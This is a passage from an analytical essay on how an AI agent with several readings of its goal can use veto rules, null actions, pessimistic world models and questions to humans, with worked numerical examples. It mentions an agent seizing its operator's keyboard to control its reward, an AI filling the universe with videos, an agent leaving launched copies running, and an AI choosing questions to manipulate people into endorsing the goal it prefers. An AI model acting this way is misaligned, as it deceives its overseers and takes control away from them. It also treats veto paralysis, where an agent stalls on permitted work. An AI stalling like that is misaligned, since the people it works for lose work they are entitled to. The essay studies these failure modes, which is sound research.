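An agent can face the same ambiguity when its world model changes, because it has to translate the null action as well as the goal into the new model. Suppose a delivery robot has only worked on the ground. When it does nothing there, it uses no motor power and stays where it is, and a human operator can take over. Then its designers give it rotors. In the air, cutting the power makes it fall, staying in place means hovering, and handing over control means calling a pilot.

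De Blanc's method doesn't remove this difficulty. It keeps the action symbols fixed, so "send no command" is the same signal in both models, but the signal can have very different effects, and for the flying robot the effect is a crash.

Suppose that the robot's goal was to look after its parcel, and that this has split into keeping the parcel undamaged and getting it delivered. Here are some invented scores for a drone that meets a storm:

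| Option | Undamaged | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | −10 | −10 |
| Hover | 0 | 0 |
| Hand over to a pilot | −1 | 3 |
| Land in a field | 2 | −2 |
| Fly on through the storm | −3 | 5 |

The choice of null action determines whether the same two readings block every alternative or none. If the null action is hovering or handing over to the pilot, every alternative is worse under at least one reading, so the drone takes the null action. If the null action is cutting the power, the other four options are all better under both readings, and the unanimity rule permits even the flight through the storm.

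The readings may also have different null actions. Suppose one translation gives the "undamaged" reading and treats hovering as doing nothing, while another gives the "delivered" reading and treats handing over as doing nothing. To be no worse than doing nothing under both, an option must score at least 0 for "undamaged" and at least 3 for "delivered". None of the five options does, including hovering, which scores too low for "delivered", and handing over, which scores too low for "undamaged".

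This is the strict form of veto paralysis, which the unanimity rule avoids only if every reading uses the same null action. When the readings use different ones, the designer can still prevent paralysis if one candidate null action is at least as good as the others under every reading. Any option that beats that candidate under every reading also beats the others, so the agent can safely use that candidate as its baseline.

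Byrnes wants programmers to write the default into the source code. But his descriptions of a stalled agent include standing still, pausing while a programmer checks what is going on, and shutting down with a request for guidance. These are much the same for a system that designs solar cells on a server, but they could be very different for a drone.

He also argues that an AGI will definitely not cause an irreversible global catastrophe by doing nothing. That is plausible if the system has only been thinking, but less plausible if it has already set up factories or launched copies of itself, because doing nothing would leave them running. In another example, he says that if he built a robot that robbed a bank, he wouldn't fool anybody by protesting that the robot did it. By the same standard, an agent that leaves its own dangerous process running is responsible for what the process does.

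### Where the agent happened to start

Even with an agreed null action, the unanimity rule favors whatever situation the agent starts in. In the lengthened corridor, an agent that came from the left and one that came from the right stopped at different cells and stayed there. That might be harmless if the two outcomes were equally good, but the rule can also leave both agents worse off.

Suppose a firm has two identical offices, each with its own agent whose goal is to keep the papers in good order. One reading of the goal rewards neatness, and the other rewards papers that are easy to find. Papers locked in cabinets score 4 for neatness and 0 for ease of finding. Papers piled on desks score 0 for neatness and 4 for ease of finding. Labelled trays score 3 on both.

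One office starts with cabinets and the other with piles. Switching from cabinets to trays loses 1 point on neatness, and switching from piles to trays loses 1 point on ease of finding, so a veto blocks each switch. The firm's total stays at 4 under each reading, while trays in both offices would raise it to 6. The agents have the same readings and the same knowledge, but following the rule leaves their owner worse off under every reading. A single agent in charge of both offices would install the trays, because the joint plan gains 2 points under each reading.

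Bewley's point that inertia can be rational doesn't answer this complaint, because it doesn't show that many agents keeping to the status quo will produce a good result.

A better defense is that the starting point can carry information. If people chose the cabinets, they may have had reasons that neither reading captures, such as confidential files. That gives the agent some reason to leave things alone, though it would have less if the arrangement had come about by chance. In a related criticism, Sunstein faults people who trust nature for assuming that things are safe until someone interferes. An agent's own earlier work deserves even less deference. If its world model has just changed, its starting point may result from decisions it made using a model it now knows was wrong.

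### When a stall is tolerable

Byrnes and the commenter disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. If a system that designs solar cells stalls on Friday evening and someone checks it on Monday, a weekend's work is lost, whereas a city may lose power if a grid controller stalls for a minute. Other things being equal, the harm from a stall is the harm per hour of delay multiplied by the number of hours until someone resumes the work.

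The hourly loss from inaction may rise if the default isn't stable. A drone whose null action is to hover will drain its battery and fall after perhaps ten minutes. Within a few minutes, it may already lack the charge to reach the address. If it compares each action with hovering for one more second, it could keep hovering until it has no good options left. To avoid this, it would have to compare each action with the eventual result of hovering.

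Byrnes also assumes that someone else can act. Programmers can inspect the paused system, and people can keep running the grid. If they are available and competent, they can make the decision when the system stalls. People become a less reliable backup as they hand over more of the work, because the operators may lose the skill or may be too few to deal with every stall. In the office example, an employee could install the trays in an afternoon, so the veto does little harm. But the drone's pilot has to answer before the battery runs out.

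## What gets a blocked agent moving again, and what does each remedy give up?

If a hovering drone's pilot doesn't answer, the drone needs another way to get moving again. Choosing between actions at random sometimes works. Moving the zero point away from the null action sometimes works too, but the agent may then take actions that some reading scores below doing nothing. The designer can also weaken the veto, remove it from some readings, or have the agent ask someone what the goal meant.

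### Tolerating some vetoes

One remedy is to let the agent act when most of its readings approve, even if a few object. Under the coin-toss model with ten independent readings, an action has 1,024 equally likely patterns of approval. One pattern has no vetoes, 10 have one, 45 have two and 120 have three.

| Vetoes allowed | One action passes | All of 100 actions fail | Chance that a passing action is bad by the right reading |
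|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 91% | 0% |
| One | 1.1% | 34% | 9% |
| Two | 5.5% | 0.4% | 18% |
| Three | 17% | practically never | 26% |

The last column assumes that one of the ten readings is right and that each is equally likely to be. An action with three vetoes then has a 3/10 chance of being bad by the right reading. The averages in the table are close to the limits of 10%, 20% and 30% because most passing actions have as many vetoes as the rule allows. The agent can lower these averages by taking the passing action with the fewest vetoes.

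Whether a veto is worth ignoring depends on the stakes. If there are ten equally likely readings, and an action gains 1 when the approving readings are right and loses L when the objecting ones are, then with one veto the action has a positive average gain as long as L is below 9. The limit falls to 4 with two vetoes and about 2.3 with three. A rule based only on the number of vetoes doesn't depend on L, so if it lets the agent track a little mud indoors despite one veto, it also lets the agent drive through lava when only one reading penalises lava.

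In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine a person choosing how many members of a group must agree before it can act. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* weighs two costs. External costs are the losses that other people's decisions impose on the person. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, because nobody consents to a loss they can block. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They climb steeply near unanimity, where each voter can hold out for the whole benefit of the deal. The best rule minimises the sum of the two.

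Buchanan and Tullock therefore recommend something close to unanimity when a decision could take away established rights. For example, a zoning board that wants to change the permitted use of a plot of land may need the agreement of nearly all the neighbours. For an agent, this suggests overriding fewer vetoes as the possible losses grow.

The comparison is weaker for decision costs. Buchanan and Tullock's next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, concludes that if these costs were negligible, a rational person would always support unanimity. An agent has no haggling or holdouts among its readings, but Buchanan and Tullock also count the bargains that a group never makes, and an agent similarly loses the good actions that a veto blocks. It also lacks one of the group's remedies. Neighbours may consent in return for money, while an action that is bad under one reading can pass only as part of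 a larger plan that makes up the loss under that reading.

Rae's *The Limits of Consensual Decision* criticises the ideal of government by consent because vulnerability to the authority of others seems inescapable. A reading that penalises inaction is similarly vulnerable to the other readings' vetoes.

Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, puts all these rules into one formula, in which a decision passes when the people who consent hold at least a share θ of the total stakes. Unanimity is the case θ = 1, and Farzulla insists that lower thresholds are relaxations of the principle, not versions of it. If we replace the stakes with the probabilities of the readings, a threshold of 0.9 means that the right reading has at most a 10% chance of opposing an approved action, however many readings there are.

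That limit applies to one action at a time. Suppose the agent will act despite a veto from one of ten equally likely readings, and it takes 100 actions with one veto each. If the vetoes are spread evenly across the readings, ten of the actions are bad by the right reading. If they all come from the same reading, there is a 10% chance that all 100 actions are bad.

Near-copies among the readings also distort the veto count. If ten readings form two camps of five, and the members of each camp always agree, every action gets 0, 5 or 10 vetoes. Allowing up to four vetoes then blocks the same actions as allowing none, while allowing five permits any action that either camp accepts.

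Tolerating one veto works well when a single pair of readings is exactly opposed, a deadlock that *minimax as an approach to reduced impact ai* describes for an AI whose default is to shut down. Any action that matters to these two readings gets exactly one veto from the pair, so the agent can do whatever all the other readings approve.

Tolerating a veto has a less obvious drawback if the agent judges each move against its current position. For example, one reading might rank three outcomes X, Y, Z from best to worst, while a second ranks them Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y. If the agent acts despite one veto, it will go from X to Z, from Z to Y and from Y back to X, with two readings in favor of each move. Someone could then charge it a small fee for each cycle. Requiring unanimity prevents this.

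With more readings, such a loop has to be longer. No reading can approve every move in a loop, so each of the n readings objects at least once. If the rule lets a move go ahead despite up to v vetoes, the loop needs at least n/v moves. With ten readings, a loop needs at least ten moves if one veto is allowed, five if two are allowed, and four if three are allowed. An agent that always compares actions with one fixed null action can't get into a loop.

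### Softening the minimum

The maximin rule can also become milder without any reading losing its say. A smooth minimum counts low scores much more heavily than high ones, but lets a large enough gain make up for a small loss. One common formula for the gains g₁ to gₙ is

s = −(1/k) · log( (1/n) · Σ exp(−k · gᵢ) )

The number k sets how strict it is. For an action with gains of +5, +5 and −1, the results are:

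| k | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3 (the average) |
| 0.5 | +1.01 |
| 1 | +0.09 |
| 2 | −0.45 |
| 10 | −0.89 |
| Very large | −1 (the minimum) |

The veto holds only when k is above about 1.1. The range from average to minimum is also the cautious half of Byrnes's scale for combining the pieces of a plan.

Armstrong's interest in smooth minimums began with his own values. He is content to add up reducing poverty and reducing existential risk with fixed weights, even if he ends up working on only one of them. But he values both generosity and reading interesting books, and would complain if he never read again because generosity scored higher. A smooth minimum gives him some of each. He also suggests it as a starting point for an AI that doesn't yet know how people trade off their values, until it learns enough to use something better suited.

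The formula keeps part of the protection. If an action passes, the mean of the n exponentials is below 1, so each one is below n and the loss under any reading is less than log(n)/k. With ten readings, this limit is about 2.3 when k is 1 and about 1.15 when k is 2. With 1,000 readings and k at 1, it is about 6.9.

A smooth minimum, unlike a hard one, depends on the number of approving readings. At k = 2, a loss of 1 outweighs two gains of 5, but with seven gains of 5 the action passes. A search that turns up many near-copies of one translation could therefore overrule an objecting reading. The result also depends on units. If the objecting reading's loss were measured as −0.5 instead of −1, the original action would pass at k = 2 with a score of +0.05. A hard veto is unaffected by such a change in units because it depends only on the sign of the loss.

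The choice of formula can also change the decision. Armstrong's version averages the scores, weighting each in proportion to exp(−score). With scores of +5, +5 and −1 and otherwise equal weights, it gives −0.97, so it blocks the action that the first formula allows at k = 1.

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues against both hard and smooth minimums, mainly because they don't take into account what the designer knows about trade-offs. Suppose there are a trillion trillion variables, one of which must never fall below zero, and nobody knows which one. An average over the possibilities treats a negative value in any one variable as a tiny risk that might be worth taking, while a minimum treats it as a disaster.

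Taking the minimum can also make an agent reckless. If one essential variable is already negative, it alone determines the worst case, so the agent will give up almost any amount of everything else for a tiny chance of raising that variable above zero. Setting the zero point at the null action prevents this, because doing nothing then never has a negative worst case.

Armstrong argues more broadly that anyone who prefers a minimum must have a reason, such as the belief that certain mistakes would be catastrophic. The designer can then ask how bad those mistakes would be and how much to give up to avoid them, and include the answer in the average as a penalty. He thinks the average would do as well or better, though he says he hasn't fully proved it. He also concedes that people may be too clever when they try to write down all their preferences, and that a crude minimum might be safer in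 practice.

A commenter objected with the example of a vehicle crossing ground that an enemy has mined. The enemy tries to put mines where the vehicle will go, so planning for the worst placement seems right. Von Neumann's theorem partly reconciles this with planning for the average, since the best worst-case plan is also best on average against some distribution of placements. But the planner has to solve the worst-case problem first to find that distribution. The case for taking the minimum over an agent's readings is weaker, because nobody chooses those readings in order to defeat the agent. It gets stronger if the agent searches hard for actions that its favorite reading happens to overrate, because the search then exploits that reading's errors, somewhat as an enemy would.

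### Dropping implausible readings

Another option is to keep a strict veto but give it to fewer readings. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that does this with world models that predict both observations and rewards. The agent gives each model a probability and updates it with experience. It keeps models in order from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a number β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over those models. The α setting of the Bayesian guardrail serves a similar purpose.

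The same cut-off would work for readings. Suppose the three readings in the earlier table of gains have probabilities of 60%, 37% and 3%. With β at 0.95, the agent keeps only the first two. Actions A and C then have positive gains under both, and maximin picks A, whose smallest gain is 3. With β at 0.98, the agent keeps all three readings and stalls again. If the probabilities are sound, the chance that the agent has dropped the right reading is below 1 − β. With β at 0.95, that chance is 3%, and A loses 3 if the dropped reading is right.

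Like α, β helps only when the readings have unequal probabilities. If 1,024 readings are equally likely, a β of 0.95 still keeps 973 of them.

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a mentor, a person or a trusted program that can choose an action for it. They prove that for any event that has never happened and is simple enough for the agent's class of world models to detect, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it, although the mentor might. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

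For each event, the proof constructs a pessimistic world model that matches the true one until the event happens and predicts a reward of 0, the lowest possible, forever after. Until the event happens, both models fit the evidence equally well, so experience can't lower the pessimistic model's probability relative to the true model's. If the agent keeps the pessimistic model, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either finds something better or defers to the mentor.

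The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the copy's probability at the start. If w is one in a million, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing. To guarantee a failure chance of at most 5%, the designer has to set β to at least 0.99999995. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor can act alone for a while first, which lets the agent rule out many wrong models and raises the starting probabilities of those that remain.

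The theorem treats doing nothing like any other action, and inaction may also bring about an unprecedented event. When every policy has a worst-case value of 0, the agent is completely blocked and defers to the mentor. If the mentor then causes an event and the reward afterwards is above 0, as Cohen and Hutter assume it always is, that reward refutes the pessimistic copy for that event. The mentor's decisions thus remove some of the obstacles that led the agent to defer.

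The agent also samples a world model and a guess about the mentor's behavior from its beliefs, and calculates how much the mentor would earn if both were true. It defers if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, and that the chance of deferring shrinks to zero.

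These results don't show how long any of this takes, and Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for environments this general. They also describe the agent as intractable except with very simple sets of models.

The agent can improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 1/2, so its average reward is 0.75. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether a very pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor, and this example shows that it need not. Informally, they expect a 99% pessimist to outperform a human mentor at most tasks, because people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real.

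The performance results depend on the surviving world models coming to agree about the consequences of the agent's actions. Readings of a goal may never converge like this. Cohen and Hutter's agent gets evidence about its goal from the rewards it observes, but an agent with a fixed utility function and several translations of it gets no such evidence.

Even after observing rewards, an agent can rank the wrong reading highest. Cohen and Hutter imagine an operator in Oxford who types in the agent's reward at a keyboard. In one model, the reward is the number entered at the keyboard, and in another it reflects how satisfied the operator is. Under the first, the agent should seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models has a reason not to, because the second gives that plan a low value. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument that needs more rigor, and it works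 only if β is high enough for the agent to keep the second model.

Armstrong, in his interview with Filan, gives a similar example in which the harmful reading is the more probable. An AI learns from videos of happy people, and the reading "make videos like these" fits the training data perfectly. The reading "make people happy" fits slightly less well, though far better than unrelated theories would. Dropping the least probable readings could remove the one the designer wanted and leave the AI free to fill the universe with videos. Armstrong thinks the video reading would be relatively easy to rule out directly, and that the next best reading would then be roughly what people want. He says he believes this strongly but hasn't proved it.

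### Asking which reading is right

When the evidence can't distinguish between the readings, the agent can ask someone. In the earlier table, it only needs to ask whether A is better than doing nothing. If the answer is yes, reading 3 is eliminated and A passes the other two. If the answer is no, only reading 3 is left, and B passes it with a gain of 1.

The number of questions needed depends on who chooses them. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight readings, so identifying one of ten takes at least four, and four are enough only if each question splits the remaining readings fairly evenly. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study a learner that can't choose its questions. Cases may arrive in the worst possible order, and for each one the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know" and see the right answer. Like El-Yaniv and Wiener's classifier,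 it answers only when all the hypotheses that fit its observations agree. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner with ten hypotheses says it at most nine times.

For example, suppose a bar owner wants to predict which groups of patrons will fight. One patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner has to say "I don't know" fewer than 90 times.

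An agent that refuses ever to be wrong can need a very large number of questions. Suppose a learner has to work out which of n yes-or-no features a rule requires to be present. If it is allowed to guess, it makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A learner that must never make a mistake may need a number of questions that grows in proportion to 2^(n/2). For n = 20, that means at most 21 mistakes for the first learner and roughly a thousand questions for the second.

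In other cases, a few questions are enough to decide among infinitely many readings. If every reading is a set of weights on d features, and the person can say exactly how much an outcome is worth, d answers are enough, because the value of any other outcome is a combination of those. If the answers are noisy, the bound given by Li and colleagues grows to about d³/ε⁴, leaving out constants and logarithms, where ε is the permitted error. For three features and an error of 0.1, that is 270,000 instead of 3. Even with a single yes-or-no question, if the person's answer varies, the agent has to ask about 185 times to learn how often they would say yes to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence.

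All these counts depend on the true hypothesis being among the candidates. If it isn't, the learner may eliminate every hypothesis and discover the problem, or the remaining hypotheses may agree on a wrong answer, which the learner then gives. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) extends the framework to cases where no candidate is perfect.

Li and colleagues designed their learner to explore, so it tries options when it doesn't know their outcomes. In one example, an agent that guesses the costs of different routes settles on one that costs 13 and never finds the one that costs 12. If the agent instead recognises which costs it doesn't know, it provisionally assumes they are zero, tries the unfamiliar route and finds that it is cheaper. This works because the worst outcome is a longer walk. An agent with vetoes assumes the worst about whatever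 it doesn't know, so it has to get the information from a person.

### When asking fails

Asking is also an action, so a reading can veto it. For the drone in the storm, handing over to a pilot scored −1 under the "undamaged" reading, so the unanimity rule blocked it. Suppose the drone could instead radio the owner to ask which goal matters more, then land in a field or fly on depending on the answer. Landing scores +2 under "undamaged" and −2 under "delivered", while flying on scores −3 and +5.

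If the drone gives each answer a probability of one half, the call gains (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5 under "undamaged" and (−2 + 5)/2 = +1.5 under "delivered", so the "undamaged" reading vetoes it. This calculation treats the call only as a lottery over actions.

The result changes if the agent also uses each reading to predict the owner's answer. If the owner meant "undamaged", they will say so, and the drone will land and gain 2 points. If the owner meant "delivered", the drone will fly on and gain 5. Neither reading then blocks the call, as long as calling lowers the score by less than 2 points. To make use of questions, the agent has to treat its readings as hypotheses about what a person would say, as well as ways of scoring outcomes.

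Even asking the owner can be blocked when one reading already approves of the present state. In the valve example, turning the valve gains 2 under one reading and loses 2 under the other. If the second reading is right, leaving the valve alone is best, so asking gains nothing and takes the owner's time. Under the strict unanimity rule, the second reading blocks the question even if asking takes no time. A designer can avoid this by exempting questions from the veto, as Cohen and Hutter do with requests to the mentor. The agent may then interrupt people constantly, and nothing in its goal penalizes questions that mislead them.

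The person also has to understand the new world model. Suppose a designer believes a corridor has four cells, but the agent knows it has five and asks whether to stand in the third cell from the left or the second from the right. The designer will reply that these are the same cell. To get a useful answer, the agent has to explain what has changed, which is easy for a corridor but much harder for a change in physics. If the agent instead asks in the designer's old terms, it has to translate the answer into its own model, which is the step it needed help with.

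Armstrong advises the agent to ask the questions that best separate reward functions that fit the data well but are hard to satisfy together. This avoids wasting questions on differences that never affect a decision. He expects some disputes to have no answer, because people's values may extend to a new case in several ways, depending on how someone presents the problem. He would then accept that there is nothing more to learn and settle for a cautious mixture of the remaining readings.

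He also worries about an agent that can predict the answers. The drone might expect a no to "Should I risk breaking your parcel?", which supports landing, and a yes to "Should I get your parcel to you today?", which supports flying on. An agent that can predict both answers can choose its own goal by choosing which question to ask.

As a partial remedy, Armstrong proposes giving the AI examples of questions and answers that people have labelled as manipulative or not, and having it prefer questions that resemble the honest ones. It could also ask people to judge new examples. But this feedback is open to the same problem, because a sufficiently capable AI could find a question that gets any answer it wants and still passes as honest by the standards it has learned.

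At that point, Armstrong thinks people have nothing left to teach the AI, because it already knows every lesson they could give and how it could have obtained the opposite one. It would have to extend its goal using its own judgment. He suggests adding extra caution at the end of that process, but this could leave the AI with vetoes that it can't remove by asking people more questions.
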